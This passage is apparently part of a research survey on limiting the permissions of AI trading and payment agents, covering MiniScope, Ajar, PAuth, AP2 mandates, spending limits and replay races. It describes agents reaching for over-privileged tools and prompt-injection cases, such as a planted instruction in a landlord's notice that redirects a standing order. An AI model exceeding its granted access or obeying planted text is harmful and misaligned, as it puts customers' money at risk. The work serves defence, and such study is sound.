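Errors caused most of these failures. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool as its first move in only 5 scenarios. In 13 scenarios it switched to a stronger tool after one weaker tool had failed, and in 35 it switched after two had failed.

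Ordinary safety training did not reliably help. One method that teaches models to refuse harmful requests cut a Qwen model's score for harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the model's failure rate on the 544 scenarios rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. None of the tasks was harmful, so there was nothing to refuse. Training models specifically to follow least privilege worked better. It cut Qwen3-8B's failure rate from 64.9% to 27%, which is still high for software that handles money.

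A cheaper idea is to tell the agent how powerful each tool is. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. They added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and compared this with an instruction to follow least privilege. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model:

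| What the agent received | Used a stronger tool too early | Finished without any stronger tool |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

The labels alone mostly delayed the agent's use of stronger tools. It tried each weaker tool once before using a stronger one, even though a second call to any weaker tool would have worked. Labels that gave only the tool's response time, which was irrelevant, did not lower the failure rate on any model, so the information about privilege did make a difference.

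Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a stronger tool but finished only 19.9% of the scenarios with no extra help. It usually tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. The benchmark counts this as an unfinished task, though a customer whose agent can't reach the broker would probably want this behaviour. Newer models may behave differently, but Parkinson and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5.5 only to draft the labels and did not test it.

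These results apply only loosely to trading. A broker's interface usually has one tool for placing an order, so the agent has no weaker tool to choose, and the danger lies in the values it enters. The instruction also includes retrying after an error, which is bad advice for orders because a connection can fail after the broker has accepted the order, and a retry would then buy the shares twice.

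### MiniScope: the narrowest scopes for a plan

MiniScope takes the choice of permissions away from the model. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, describe a program that sits between the agent and the customer's accounts and holds the real credentials. It works as follows:

1. MiniScope reads each service's public documentation and lists the operations that each OAuth scope allows.
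2. It arranges the scopes in a hierarchy. If scope B allows everything that scope A allows and more, B goes above A.
3. The agent submits its plan as a set of tool calls.
4. A solver finds the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call in the plan.
5. MiniScope asks the user to approve any scope in that set that the agent doesn't already have. The user can allow it once, for this session or always, or can refuse.
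6. MiniScope checks each call against the approved scopes, and attaches the real credential only if the call passes.

The solver chooses scopes by solving a small integer programme. Let x(v) be 1 if the solver chooses scope v and 0 otherwise, and let n(v) be the number of operations that scope v allows. The solver minimises the sum of n(v) × x(v), on the condition that each call is covered by at least one chosen scope.

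Suppose a broker has a market-data scope with two operations, an order scope with three, and a full-access scope with all eight of its operations. An agent that needs a quote and an order could use full access, which permits 8 operations, or the two narrow scopes, which together permit 2 + 3 = 5. The solver picks the narrow scopes because they permit fewer operations. The choice is harder in real services because scopes overlap. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations can be reached by more than one route through the hierarchy, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately may not minimise the total.

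Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Dropbox, using requests written by a language model. For comparison, they asked five models to choose the scopes themselves. The three commercial models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, matched the answer from MiniScope's solver 70–83% of the time, and the two open models matched it 20–34% of the time. MiniScope added 1–6% to the running time. For requests that involved several services, the agent took about 4.9 seconds alone, 5.2 with MiniScope, and 20.5 when GPT-5 chose the scopes.

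The solver also found six connectors in ChatGPT and Claude that requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra scopes let it change and delete emails, although ChatGPT advertised it as read-only.

A broker would need to change how MiniScope weights scopes. MiniScope counts operations, so it treats a scope with three order operations as narrower than one with five read operations. If both scopes let the agent check the cash balance, MiniScope would select the one that also allows trading. The design allows other weights, so a broker could weight order operations much more heavily.

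Some tasks have no single narrowest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that about 30–33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, have several minimal sets, each allowing different operations, compared with 3.2% for Google's services. Somebody then has to judge which set would do the least harm, and a solver can only apply that judgement.

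MiniScope's main limit for trading is that it protects only at the level of scopes. Zhu and colleagues do not try to prevent attacks that use another tool in an approved scope, or the same tool with different values. They chose this coarse level to avoid sending users too many requests.

### How much a list of tools leaves open

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, present a testing tool of the same name that shows how much it matters to leave the values in a tool call unrestricted. They built it on AgentDojo, a common test environment with simulated banking, chat, travel and office tasks. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the rent by raising a standing order from 1,100 to 1,200. An attacker has planted an instruction in the notice to redirect a different standing order to the attacker's account. The correct call and the attacker's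 call use the same tool with different values.

Ajar offers a security system thousands of calls that the task doesn't need and records which ones it would allow. Each call is weighted by the harm it could do, from 1 for a needless read to 27 for an irreversible payment. The leakage is the allowed calls' share of the total weight. If the only calls offered were a needless read and a needless irreversible payment, allowing just the read would give a leakage of 1/28, or about 4%, while allowing just the payment would give 27/28, or about 96%.

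Across 97 tasks, a list that allowed exactly the tools each task needed, with any values, leaked 35.5% and would have permitted 99 of 609 attacks. A list that also fixed the values leaked 0.2% and would have permitted one attack. Sharma and colleagues wrote both lists from the benchmark's own answers, which no real system has in advance, so the lists show what is possible at each level of detail. They did not test MiniScope, but it probably couldn't do better than 35.5% on these tasks because a scope is a group of tools.

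The exact percentages depend on the weights and on Ajar's rules about which calls a task needs. AgentDojo's checks confirm only 27% of the decisions made under those rules. These uncertainties hardly affect the conclusion because the gap between the two lists is so wide.

### PAuth: permission for one operation

The same four researchers had already proposed a way to fix the values, called PAuth, in *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). PAuth is a form of task-scoped authorisation, meaning permission for the particular operations that one task needs, including their amounts and targets.

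They divide an operation into an operator, such as "transfer", and its operands, such as "$100" and "Bob". An OAuth scope covers the operator but doesn't limit the operands. They argue that finer scopes can't solve this, because there are too many combinations of amounts and payees and some amounts are unknown when the user gives consent. Standard formats for stating limits can't handle unknown amounts either, since nobody can write "a quarter of my Citi balance" as a dollar figure before looking up the balance.

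PAuth therefore derives the permission from the user's own words. Take the task "if my Citi card balance is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from my Chase account":

1. The user signs the text of the task, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. A language model at Chase translates the task into a short program in a restricted language. Chase never runs this program.
3. Ordinary code extracts the one call that Chase should expect, which the researchers call a slice. Here it is a transfer to Citi of the balance divided by four, on condition that the balance is above $1,000.
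4. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed "envelope", which records where the number came from.
5. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches the envelope. Chase checks the signature, the condition, the payee and the sum 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300, then makes the payment. If the agent had asked for $301, or named another payee, Chase would have asked the user first.

Only the translation in step 2 uses a language model. The other steps are deterministic, so the same call with the same envelopes always gets the same answer. The bank's model receives the user's task and a list of tools but no web pages or emails, so planted text doesn't reach it unless the user has pasted some into the task.

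The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, 16 of them in banking, and on 634 calls that departed from the task by changing a value, using another tool or skipping a condition. PAuth allowed all 100 tasks and stopped all 634 calls. GPT-4.1 wrote the programs in the main runs, and three other models also wrote correct programs for the subsets of tasks they were tested on. Translating a task into a program cost between $0.002 and $0.038.

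The researchers got these perfect scores after rewording tasks that were vague or referred to a file. With the original wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks went through without a question to the user. The researchers also designed the 634 bad calls themselves, and none of the three types involves repeating a correct call, a common mistake for trading agents.

### One instruction under both methods

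The customer in the earlier example has $20,000 in cash and wants to buy $100 of a share when it falls 2%. The share closed at $50, so the trigger is $49.

Under MiniScope, the agent's plan is to get a quote and place an order. At CrossTrade, where the trade scope includes reading, MiniScope's solver would choose that scope, so the customer would grant the same broad permission as before. At a broker with separate scopes for quotes and orders, the solver would choose only those two, and the agent would have no access to the account history.

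Under PAuth, the broker's model might derive a rule to buy $100 of the share only if its price is at most 0.98 times yesterday's close. Neither team tested a trading instruction, so the table is based on each method's published rules.

| Order the agent sends | MiniScope, once the customer has approved the trade scope | PAuth, with the rule above |
|---|---|---|
| $100 of the share at $49 | Allows | Allows |
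| 100 shares at $49, or $4,900 | Allows | Asks the customer |
| $20,000 of a thinly traded stock | Allows | Asks the customer |
| $100 of the share at $50 | Allows | Asks the customer |
| A second $100 of the share at $49 | Allows, unless the customer chose "allow once" | Probably allows |

PAuth does much better, but the last row shows a serious weakness. The check that Sharma and colleagues describe compares the tool, the conditions and the values with the rule, and they don't mention counting earlier calls. A second identical order therefore fits the rule as well as the first, although they say that no permission remains after the task is done. A broker could prevent the repeat by cancelling the rule once the agent has used it.

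A signed quote can also go out of date. Suppose the agent gets a signed quote of $49 in the morning and sends its order in the afternoon, when the price is back at $52. The envelope still proves that the broker quoted $49. Sharma and colleagues leave the server to check data that changes, which is reasonable here because the broker knows the current price and can check it again.

PAuth also compares every value in the call, including fields the customer never mentioned, such as whether the order is a market order or a limit order. If the agent fills in one of these differently from the broker's model, the broker may question a good order.

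PAuth works most precisely when an instruction leaves nothing to judgement, but those are the tasks where a customer least needs AI. An ordinary limit order for two shares at $49, for example, does nearly the same job as the $100 instruction and needs no agent. If a customer instead says "buy whichever bank stock looks cheap", no server can predict which stock the agent will choose, so PAuth would ask the customer about every purchase. A Robinhood Loop that looks for opportunities overnight would trigger these requests constantly.

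### Elastic least privilege

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose giving an agent a small baseline of permissions and letting it borrow more for short periods, within an outer limit that its owner sets. Each loan draws on a budget that refills over time. The agent loses the extra permissions when the loan expires or the budget runs out.

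The cost per minute is s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …), with one term for each borrowed permission. The power w could be 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent keeps asking. The factor s rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. The main forbidden combination is having read untrusted text, seen private data and gained the power to change things or send data out, all in one session. For an agent with one of these three properties, s is 1.5. With two, s is 3, and the system refuses any request that would add the third.

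The authors illustrate this with a simulated coding agent that has a budget of 600 units, which refills at 5 units a minute. An agent that borrowed write access only when it was ready to fix a fault used 93 units and held that access for 6 minutes. Borrowing read and write access for 20 minutes at the start would have used 240 units. The authors chose the settings to make the idea easy to see and do not present the simulation as evidence that the idea works. The experiment with labels tested one part of the idea, whether agents respond to visible costs, but had no budget to enforce those costs.

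For the $100 instruction, the agent could borrow the trade permission when the price reached $49 and return it a minute later. A thief who stole the credential on any other day couldn't trade with it. But during that minute the agent could still spend $20,000. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that their bound limits exposure and not harm, since some harm takes only seconds. The sample budget would hardly restrict the agent either. If trading counts as writing and the agent has only one of the three properties, the permission uses 3 × 1.5 = 4.5 units a minute, which is less than the refill.

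The ban on combining all three properties would affect trading much more. An agent that reads forum posts, sees the customer's balances and places orders has all three, so the system would refuse it permission to trade. Many of the trading agents on sale work this way. The owner could approve exceptions, or could use separate agents to read the forums and to trade, and clean whatever passes between them. The ban would not affect the $100 instruction, which needs no forum posts.

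### How people respond to repeated requests

All three proposals leave a request to a person when the rules don't settle it. There is little evidence on how carefully people read such requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts, and they take this as a sign that people approve broad requests so they can get on with their work.

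That may be right, but the figure doesn't show it. If 93 of every 100 requests were reasonable, a perfectly careful user would also approve 93%. A better test would mix unwanted requests in with reasonable ones and measure how many of the unwanted ones users approve. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a study like this as future work.

Zhu and colleagues estimated how often MiniScope would interrupt people, using three months of invented Gmail requests. Between 18% and 60% of requests led to a prompt, depending on the type of user. A user simulated by a language model got about a quarter as many prompts as it would have if each tool had needed its own approval. But simulated users don't get tired or bored, so the experiment measures the number of interruptions but not how well people handle them.

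Asking the user to approve every call is clearly worse. Of PAuth's 100 tasks, 44 need at least three tool calls and 26 need at least five. Many of those calls contain intermediate figures that the user never mentioned and can't easily check.

### Tests on financial tasks

Few experiments test finance directly. The benchmark from Yang and colleagues has a business category that mixes finance with company administration and online shopping. In that category, GPT-5.2 had a failure rate of 9.2% and Qwen3.5-397B had one of 36.8%, both close to the models' overall rates. AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks are closer to trading, but they involve payments and standing orders.

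The loss from a wrong payment depends largely on the payee and the amount, but a trade can also lose money through a bad price. A PAuth rule that fixed only the coin and the amount would cap the loss but still allow overpriced purchases like those in the 3Commas thefts, so a trading rule also needs a maximum price.

Shajari (2026) tested a trading case in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*. In his system, an agent's authority shrinks when the evidence that justified it no longer applies. For example, if a firm has tested its agent only in calm markets and prices start to swing wildly, the system could cut the agent's position limits, require human approval or limit it to making recommendations.

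The system numbers each version of the agent's authority. Suppose the system approves an order under version 41, and the agent's limits shrink while the order waits in a queue. The current version becomes 42, so the gateway in front of the broker refuses the old approval. An ordinary OAuth token would still be valid, because the token has not changed.

The tests ran scripted scenarios against a simulated broker and showed that the software follows its own rules. They don't show whether it prevents bad trades or how often it would block good ones.

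### Errors in deriving the permission

Task-scoped authorisation may not stop an agent from placing the wrong order, because the model that derives the permission can also misread the user's instruction and approve that order. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of the field, notes that PAuth's slices can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for a broader slice than the user intended.

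Ajar's results show that such errors are common when models write the rules. In AC4A, one of the systems it tested, a model writes the permissions once for each task. With Anthropic's Sonnet 5, AC4A allowed a rent of zero as well as the correct rent of 1,200. With the smaller Haiku 4.5, it refused even the correct rent. Three runs with Sonnet 5 on identical input leaked between 9.6% and 13.6%, and agents completed 85.6% of tasks without AC4A but only 50.5% with it. Progent, another system in which a model writes limits on tools and values, leaked about 10% with Sonnet 5 but didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. The quality of the derivation therefore varies a lot between designs.

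Sharma and colleagues reply that ambiguity is a separate problem, because under OAuth even a perfectly clear instruction to pay Bob $100 gives an agent too much power. They also argue that mistakes in PAuth are usually safe, because it blocks whatever the rules don't allow. A wrong rule will normally stop a good call, and it would let a bad call through only if the call happened to match it.

The first reply is correct, but the second is too optimistic. The agent and the broker read the same sentence, so if it is ambiguous, both models may misread it in the same way, and the wrong order will then match the wrong rule without any coincidence. For example, "Buy $100 when it falls 2%" could mean once or every time. If both models take it to mean every time, the broker will keep approving $100 orders until the $20,000 is gone.

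One of the slices that Sharma and colleagues print seems to contain an error that makes it too strict, although two of the researchers had checked every slice by hand. A user who has just moved house asks the agent to update the rent payment with the new landlord's account number. The slice looks for an existing standing order that pays the new landlord. A real customer's order would presumably still pay the old one, so the bank would find no match and would question a legitimate change. The researchers report that the task went through, so their test data may have been unusual.

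Moving the error is still worthwhile, because a derived permission is easier to check than an agent's behaviour. The broker derives the permission once, before the agent has read any forum posts, and can show it to the customer in plain words. Sharma and colleagues suggest a similar step, in which the agent restates the task and the user confirms it. For the $100 instruction, the broker might show: "Buy $100 of this share every time its price is at least 2% below the previous close. No end date." A customer who wanted a single purchase would have a good chance of noticing "every time" before the agent placed any orders.

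## Permissions that state amount, payee and expiry

A broker that derives "buy $100 of this share" from a customer's sentence still has to record that limit and check each order against it. Three existing designs provide ways to do both, and the customer approves figures in them, so the server doesn't have to interpret anyone's words. Rich Authorization Requests add detailed limits to OAuth. Britain's variable recurring payments let software send bank payments up to amounts the customer has set. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) puts limits into signed mandates that shops and payment companies can check. All three were designed mainly for payments, so a broker would have to adapt them to share orders.

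### Rich Authorization Requests

A scope can permit an application to make payments, but it can't restrict the application to sending €45 to one merchant. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396; Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) adds a field called authorization_details, which an application can send wherever it would send a scope. The field holds a list of objects in JSON, a common text format for structured data. Each object must include a type, which determines how the server reads the rest.

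The main example is a payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A". The object names the bank's payment server, the amount and currency, the merchant's name and account number, and a payment reference. It also lists three permitted actions, which are to start the payment, check its status and cancel it. The bank shows these details to the customer and, if the customer agrees, issues a token for this payment.

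The authorisation server asks the user for consent and passes the approved details to the resource server, either inside the token or when the resource server looks the token up. The resource server must then compare each payment with the approved amount and payee. If it checks only that the token is valid, the amount and payee limits shown on the consent screen are not enforced.

The authorisation server must reject any request with a type or field that it doesn't recognise, so a developer who misspells the name of a spending limit gets an error. If the server accepted unrecognised fields, it might ignore the misspelled limit and issue a token without one.

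Under the standard, an object permits every combination of the values it lists, so one that lists the actions "buy" and "sell" and the shares A and B permits all four combinations. A customer who wants the agent to buy A and sell B needs two objects. An application can also send an ordinary scope alongside the details, and each server decides how to combine them. If a broker added the two together, an old trade scope would make a $100 limit pointless. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that each interface use either scopes or details, but not both.

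The customer can fill in part of the grant. In one example, an application asks to see account information without naming any accounts, and the customer chooses the accounts on the bank's consent screen. A broker could use the same step to let a customer limit an agent to a practice account, which CrossTrade's scopes can't do.

The standard provides a place to state limits, but each bank or broker has to define their format and meaning. There is also no general way to tell which of two grants is narrower. Suppose an agent has permission to spend $300 a day and asks to swap it for $1,000 a week. The swap would lower the most it can spend in a five-day trading week from $1,500 to $1,000, but raise the most it can spend in one day from $300 to $1,000. Neither grant is narrower, so the broker should ask the customer for approval again.

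### Variable recurring payments in Britain

British banks already apply limits of this kind to variable recurring payments (VRPs). A VRP is one of a series of payments that a provider makes under a single long-held consent. This definition comes from OBIE, which had to write the standard under a 2020 order from the UK's competition regulator. The customer logs in at the bank and approves the consent once, and the provider can then send payments of different sizes without asking each time.

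Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments* sets out what the consent must contain:

- the name on the payee's account
- the payee's account details, such as the account number and sort code
- the maximum for each payment
- the maximum for each period, which can be a day, week, fortnight, month, half-year or year
- an end date, or a statement that the consent is ongoing

According to Open Banking, the provider must let the customer choose the limits or change any it has pre-filled. The bank then enforces them in real time, at least according to *Variable Recurring Payment*, a glossary entry from the payments company Spark.

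The month in a monthly payment limit can run from the date of consent or follow the calendar. Suppose a customer allows £100 a payment and £300 a month from 16 April. If the month follows the calendar, the limit is pro-rated, so the customer would expect a limit of about £150 for the rest of April. After that, the provider could send three payments of £100 on 31 May and three more on 1 June, when the monthly limit resets, so the customer would pay £600 in two days.

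The end date is also easy to neglect. According to *VRP consent*, documentation from the payments provider Modulr, the customer must set two maximum amounts but can leave the end date blank. A limit of £300 a month with no end date permits £3,600 a year for as long as the consent lasts. Stateless Group's *A supervisory framework ensuring consumer protections for PSD2 payments in the UK* (2021) warns that a consent is riskier if its maximum is large or its end date is distant or missing.

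Variable recurring payments (VRPs) began with "sweeping", which moves money between a customer's own accounts, for example from a current account to savings. Danske Bank's *Variable Recurring Payments* describes a working interface for sweeping. The software gets a temporary token, creates a consent with amounts and periods, and sends the customer to the bank to confirm it. API Evangelist, a website about software interfaces, reports that VRPs are increasingly used to pay businesses too.

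There is no good evidence that AI agents were making VRPs in 2026, but the consent would suit them well because it limits the payee and amount no matter what software triggers the payments. If the bank accepts the customer's agentic account as a payee, a consent for £100 a month would also limit a trading agent indirectly, by capping how fast it could top up that account after losing money. It wouldn't limit what the agent buys.

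### AP2 and its signed mandates

The customer's bank holds a VRP consent, so a shop can't inspect it. AP2 instead gives the agent signed mandates to show to each company involved in a purchase. Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025 with more than sixty partners, according to *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a chapter of an online book.

There are two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate protects the business and the payment mandate protects the funds, according to UCP's *AP2 Mandates*. Each has an open form, which sets limits in advance, and a closed form, which covers one finished purchase. The mandate contents below come from AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*.

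| | Checkout mandate | Payment mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Open form | Permitted merchants, items and quantities | Permitted payees, cards or accounts, amounts, total budget, frequency and dates |
| Closed form | The merchant's signed checkout, with a hash of it | Payee, amount, card or account, and the same hash |
| Who checks it | The merchant | The company that issues the payment credential, the card network if there is one, and the merchant's payment processor |

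One of AP2's sample tasks is to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100, which is much like the instruction to buy a share when it falls 2%. The purchase would go as follows:

1. The agent repeats the task back to the customer and drafts the two open mandates.
2. A "trusted surface", meaning a screen that no language model controls, displays the mandates. The customer approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and can then leave.
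3. The price falls to $95. The merchant signs a checkout that lists the shoes and the price.
4. The agent signs the two closed mandates with its own key. The open mandates name that key, so a thief who copies them can't use them without it.
5. The credential issuer checks the payment against the customer's limits and releases a payment token. The merchant checks the items against the checkout mandate.
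6. The merchant and the payment processor return signed receipts.

The companies must make these checks in ordinary code, even if they use AI elsewhere. AP2 assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it treats every agent as a possible attacker and relies on the limits to contain the damage. In the shoe example, a misled agent might choose a bad seller from the permitted list, but it couldn't spend $500.

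A signed open mandate would also help in a dispute, because it would record the customer's instructions. Robinhood may lack such a record when customers use outside agents. However, AP2 allows the company that provides the agent to sign with its own key after the customer approves. This signature is weaker evidence than the customer's own, because it shows that the company vouches for the approval.

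The documentation defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but its short example of that limit sets it to 100.50. A longer example uses 20000, which is $200 in cents. A verifier that read the figure as dollars would allow $20,000. A broker adopting the format should first test that its verifier reads amounts as cents.

### Adoption and the replay problem

AP2 is still young. Version 0.2 appeared in April 2026, and further work has moved to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body. The Universal Commerce Protocol, a standard for shopping through agents, includes AP2 as an optional extension that becomes active only when both the business and the shopping platform support it. The sixty launch partners are therefore a poor guide to how many companies use AP2. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found no complete public deployment to test and had to build their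 own.

Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) point out a serious gap in the first version of AP2 in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*: it did not require a verifier to refuse a mandate that somebody had already used. If an agent sent the $95 mandate three times before it expired, every signature would be valid and the customer could pay $285. An agent may do this by accident, retrying when a reply gets lost. A thief could also find a mandate in a debugging log and submit it again.

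Lan and colleagues at eBay propose two extra checks. The verifier computes a hash of the task, agent, merchant and permitted action, and compares it with a hash inside the signed mandate, so that a mandate for one merchant fails at another. It also records each mandate's unique number and refuses any mandate that reuses one. In their simulation, a verifier with both checks stopped every attack, while one that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none.

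The perfect score is less impressive than it sounds, because the attacks were of the kinds that the new checks look for and the simpler verifier could not detect. The timing result is more useful because it shows that speed is a weak reason to leave the checks out. They took about 3.8 milliseconds on average at 10,000 transactions a second.

Version 0.2 of AP2 partly closes the gap. An agent must not submit a second purchase under the same open mandate until it has a receipt showing that the first one failed. But payment companies "may" reject overlapping mandates and are not required to, so the only firm duty falls on the agent's software, which AP2 treats as a possible attacker. Requiring payment companies to refuse a second use would be safer.

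Aviv and colleagues consider manipulation before signing a greater risk than replay. They rate the severity of planted text that shapes a mandate at 7.2 out of 10, and replay at 6.3, or 6.7 if several agents can reuse one mandate at once. These scores are rough judgements, but the order seems right. Making a mandate single-use doesn't prevent payment to the wrong merchant if planted text got that merchant onto the list and the customer approved it.

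### A sample grant for a trading agent

A broker could put similar limits into the authorization_details field. The grant below lets an agent trade only XYZ shares, in one account, for 30 days, with a maximum of $100 per order and $300 of purchases per day. The fields "type", "identifier" and "actions" come from Rich Authorization Requests. The other field names, and the type "share_order", are invented.

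```json
{
  "type": "share_order",
  "identifier": "agent-account-1",
  "actions": ["buy", "sell"],
  "share": "XYZ",
  "currency": "USD",
  "max_per_order": "100.00",
  "max_purchases_per_day": "300.00",
  "first_day": "2026-12-01",
  "last_day": "2026-12-30"
}
```

Suppose the agent sends five orders from the permitted account, four of them on 10 December.

| Order | Broker's decision | Purchases counted that day |
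|---|---|---|
| Buy $100 of XYZ at $49 | Allow | $100 |
| Buy 100 shares of XYZ at $49, or $4,900 | Refuse, over $100 | $100 |
| Buy $100 of a thinly traded stock | Refuse, wrong share | $100 |
| Buy another $100 of XYZ at $49 | Allow | $200 |
| Buy $100 of XYZ on 31 December | Refuse, expired | $0 |

An ordinary trade scope would have allowed all five. The grant also protects the customer's other accounts, and anyone who stole the token could buy only XYZ.

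The fourth order is still a problem if the customer wanted a single purchase. The period has 21 US trading days, so the agent can buy 21 × $300 = $6,300 of XYZ without breaking a limit. A customer who wants to spend $100 once needs another field that caps total purchases at $100. The grant also leaves out the 2% fall, so the agent could buy at $50 or $60.

Orders without a fixed price need an extra rule. If XYZ trades at $49.90, two shares cost $99.80 and the order passes the limit check. By the time the order reaches the market, the price may have risen to $50.20, so the customer pays $100.40. The broker could require every order to state a maximum price, then multiply that price by the number of shares before checking the limit.

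### Why two orders can pass the same check

The $100 limit is easy to enforce because the broker needs only the order and the grant. Enforcing the daily limit also requires a record of what the agent has already bought. The broker is the natural place to keep that record because it sees every order for the account. The token can't hold the record because the broker fixes the token's contents when issuing it. The agent's own count would be unreliable, since a faulty agent might count wrongly and a thief wouldn't keep count.

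A total at the broker can still fail if two orders arrive together. After the fourth order in the table, the agent has bought $200 and has $100 left for the day. It then sends two more $100 orders at the same moment, and two of the broker's servers handle them:

1. The first server reads the total, which is $200.
2. The second server reads the total before the first has changed it, so it also gets $200.
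3. Each server calculates $200 + $100 = $300, which is within the limit, and approves its order.
4. The agent has now bought $400.

Ten orders at once could take the total to $1,200. Agents are quite likely to do this by accident, since they often run tasks in parallel and retry calls that seem to have failed. AP2's rule for its total budget allows the same error, because the verifier checks the budget and approves a payment before adding it to the total. A second payment could therefore be approved before the first is counted.

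The remedy is to reserve the amount before approving the order. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) applies this to payments by company agents. In its example, an agent has $5,000 left of its monthly limit when two $4,000 requests arrive together. The system handles reservations one at a time, so it sets aside $4,000 for one request and refuses the other because only $1,000 remains.

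At a broker, the process might run like this:

1. The broker checks the limit and reserves $100 in a single step that no other order can interrupt.
2. It approves the order and sends it to the market.
3. If the order goes through, the reservation becomes a purchase. If the market rejects the order or it expires, the broker releases the $100.
4. If only $60 of the order goes through and the agent cancels the rest, the broker counts $60 and releases $40.

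With this rule, the first of the two simultaneous orders brings the day's total to $300, including reservations. The second would bring the total to $400, so the broker refuses that order.

Blackburn and colleagues also deal with lost replies. If the system sends a payment and gets no reply, it must check whether the payment went through before trying again. A broker should likewise keep the $100 reserved until it confirms whether the order went through, because releasing the money too early could let a retry take the agent over the limit.

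*Provable Authority* describes a design by ChainIT, a company that wants to sell it, and reports no test. But the basic technique is sound and doesn't depend on the rest of ChainIT's system. One drawback customers would notice is that an order to buy XYZ at $45 might wait all day without going through, and would use up a third of the daily limit while it waited.

The reservation is still needed even if each mandate is single-use, as Lan and colleagues propose, because two $100 mandates can each be used once and together exceed the daily limit.

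### Losses from repeated trading

A limit on each order doesn't cap the losses from repeated buying and selling. Suppose an agent that buys $100 of a thinly traded share can sell it at once for only $99, so the customer loses $1 on each round trip. The US stock market is open for 390 minutes a day, so an agent that makes one round trip a minute loses $390 a day. Over 21 trading days, that comes to $8,190, although no order was larger than $100 and the agent never held more than $100 of the share.

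The loss would be far smaller for a heavily traded share. If the gap between the buying and selling prices of a $50 share is one cent, a round trip with $100 costs about two cents, and 390 of them cost about $8.

A daily limit helps only if the broker handles sales properly. If the agent buys $100 of XYZ and then sells it, the broker must decide how much of the $300 allowance to restore. Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs* include a similar question about recalculating the amount left in a period after a refund. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, argue that an agent refunded for something it can still use should get back the money but not the permission it used up.

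The table compares the possible rules for XYZ. It assumes that the account holds $20,000, that the agent makes at most one round trip a minute, and that it sells only shares it bought under the grant. The last column shows the loss if everything the agent buys turns out to be worthless.

| Limits, with $100 an order in every case | Round trips in a day | Loss in a day at $1 each | Worst loss in 21 trading days |
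|---|---|---|---|
| No daily limit | 390 | $390 | $20,000 |
| $300 a day, and a sale gives back the full $100 | 390 | $390 | $20,000 |
| $300 a day, and a sale gives back the $99 received | 201 | $201 | $6,300 |
| $300 a day, and a sale gives back nothing | 3 | $3 | $6,300 |
| The same, with $500 of purchases in total | 3, and 5 altogether | $3, and $5 altogether | $500 |

The second rule limits only how much the agent can hold at once, so the agent can keep trading all day. The worst loss is still $20,000 because the agent can sell a worthless purchase for almost nothing, get the full $100 of allowance back, and buy again. The third rule limits net spending, which stops the agent after 201 round trips. The fourth is the simplest and by far the safest, since every purchase permanently uses up part of the allowance.

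Only the cap on total purchases limits the worst-case loss to a sum the customer has chosen for the whole period. This works because an agent can't lose more on its purchases than it paid for them, as long as it doesn't borrow and the broker counts fees as part of the cost. The agent must also be unable to sell shares the customer already owned. If it could sell $10,000 of those at a bad price, the customer might lose thousands of dollars without the agent buying anything. The sample grant permits sales of XYZ without this restriction, so it is safe only in an account that starts with no shares.

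A broker could also stop the agent once it had lost a set amount, say $50. This would end the round trips after 50 sales even if the customer had set a high limit on purchases. But like CrossTrade's account controls, a loss limit acts only after the agent has lost money, so it is better used with a cap on purchases than in place of one.

### Whether brokers accept these grants

No broker discussed so far documents a securities-order grant like the sample. Alpaca, TradeStation and Tradier publish only plain scopes, and outside applications cannot request Robinhood's limits on agents as permissions. Other brokers may accept detailed grants, perhaps under private agreements. A broker could advertise the types it supports in a field that Lodderstedt and colleagues define for the authorisation server's public description.

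Adoption has been slow partly because an application can't easily find out how to write a valid request. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that RFC 9396 has no standard way to describe each type of authorisation detail, so developers depend on separate arrangements with each company. An agent that worked with five brokers might need five versions of the sample grant. Zehavi proposes that servers publish a machine-readable description of every type they accept.

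Zehavi also proposes a new error for requests that exceed a grant. When an agent with a $100 limit tries to spend $150, the server could refuse and return a ready-made request for the missing permission. This would save developers work, but if planted text made a trading agent attempt a $5,000 order, the customer might see a properly formatted request for $5,000 from their own agent. A broker could avoid this risk by refusing to raise amounts on demand.

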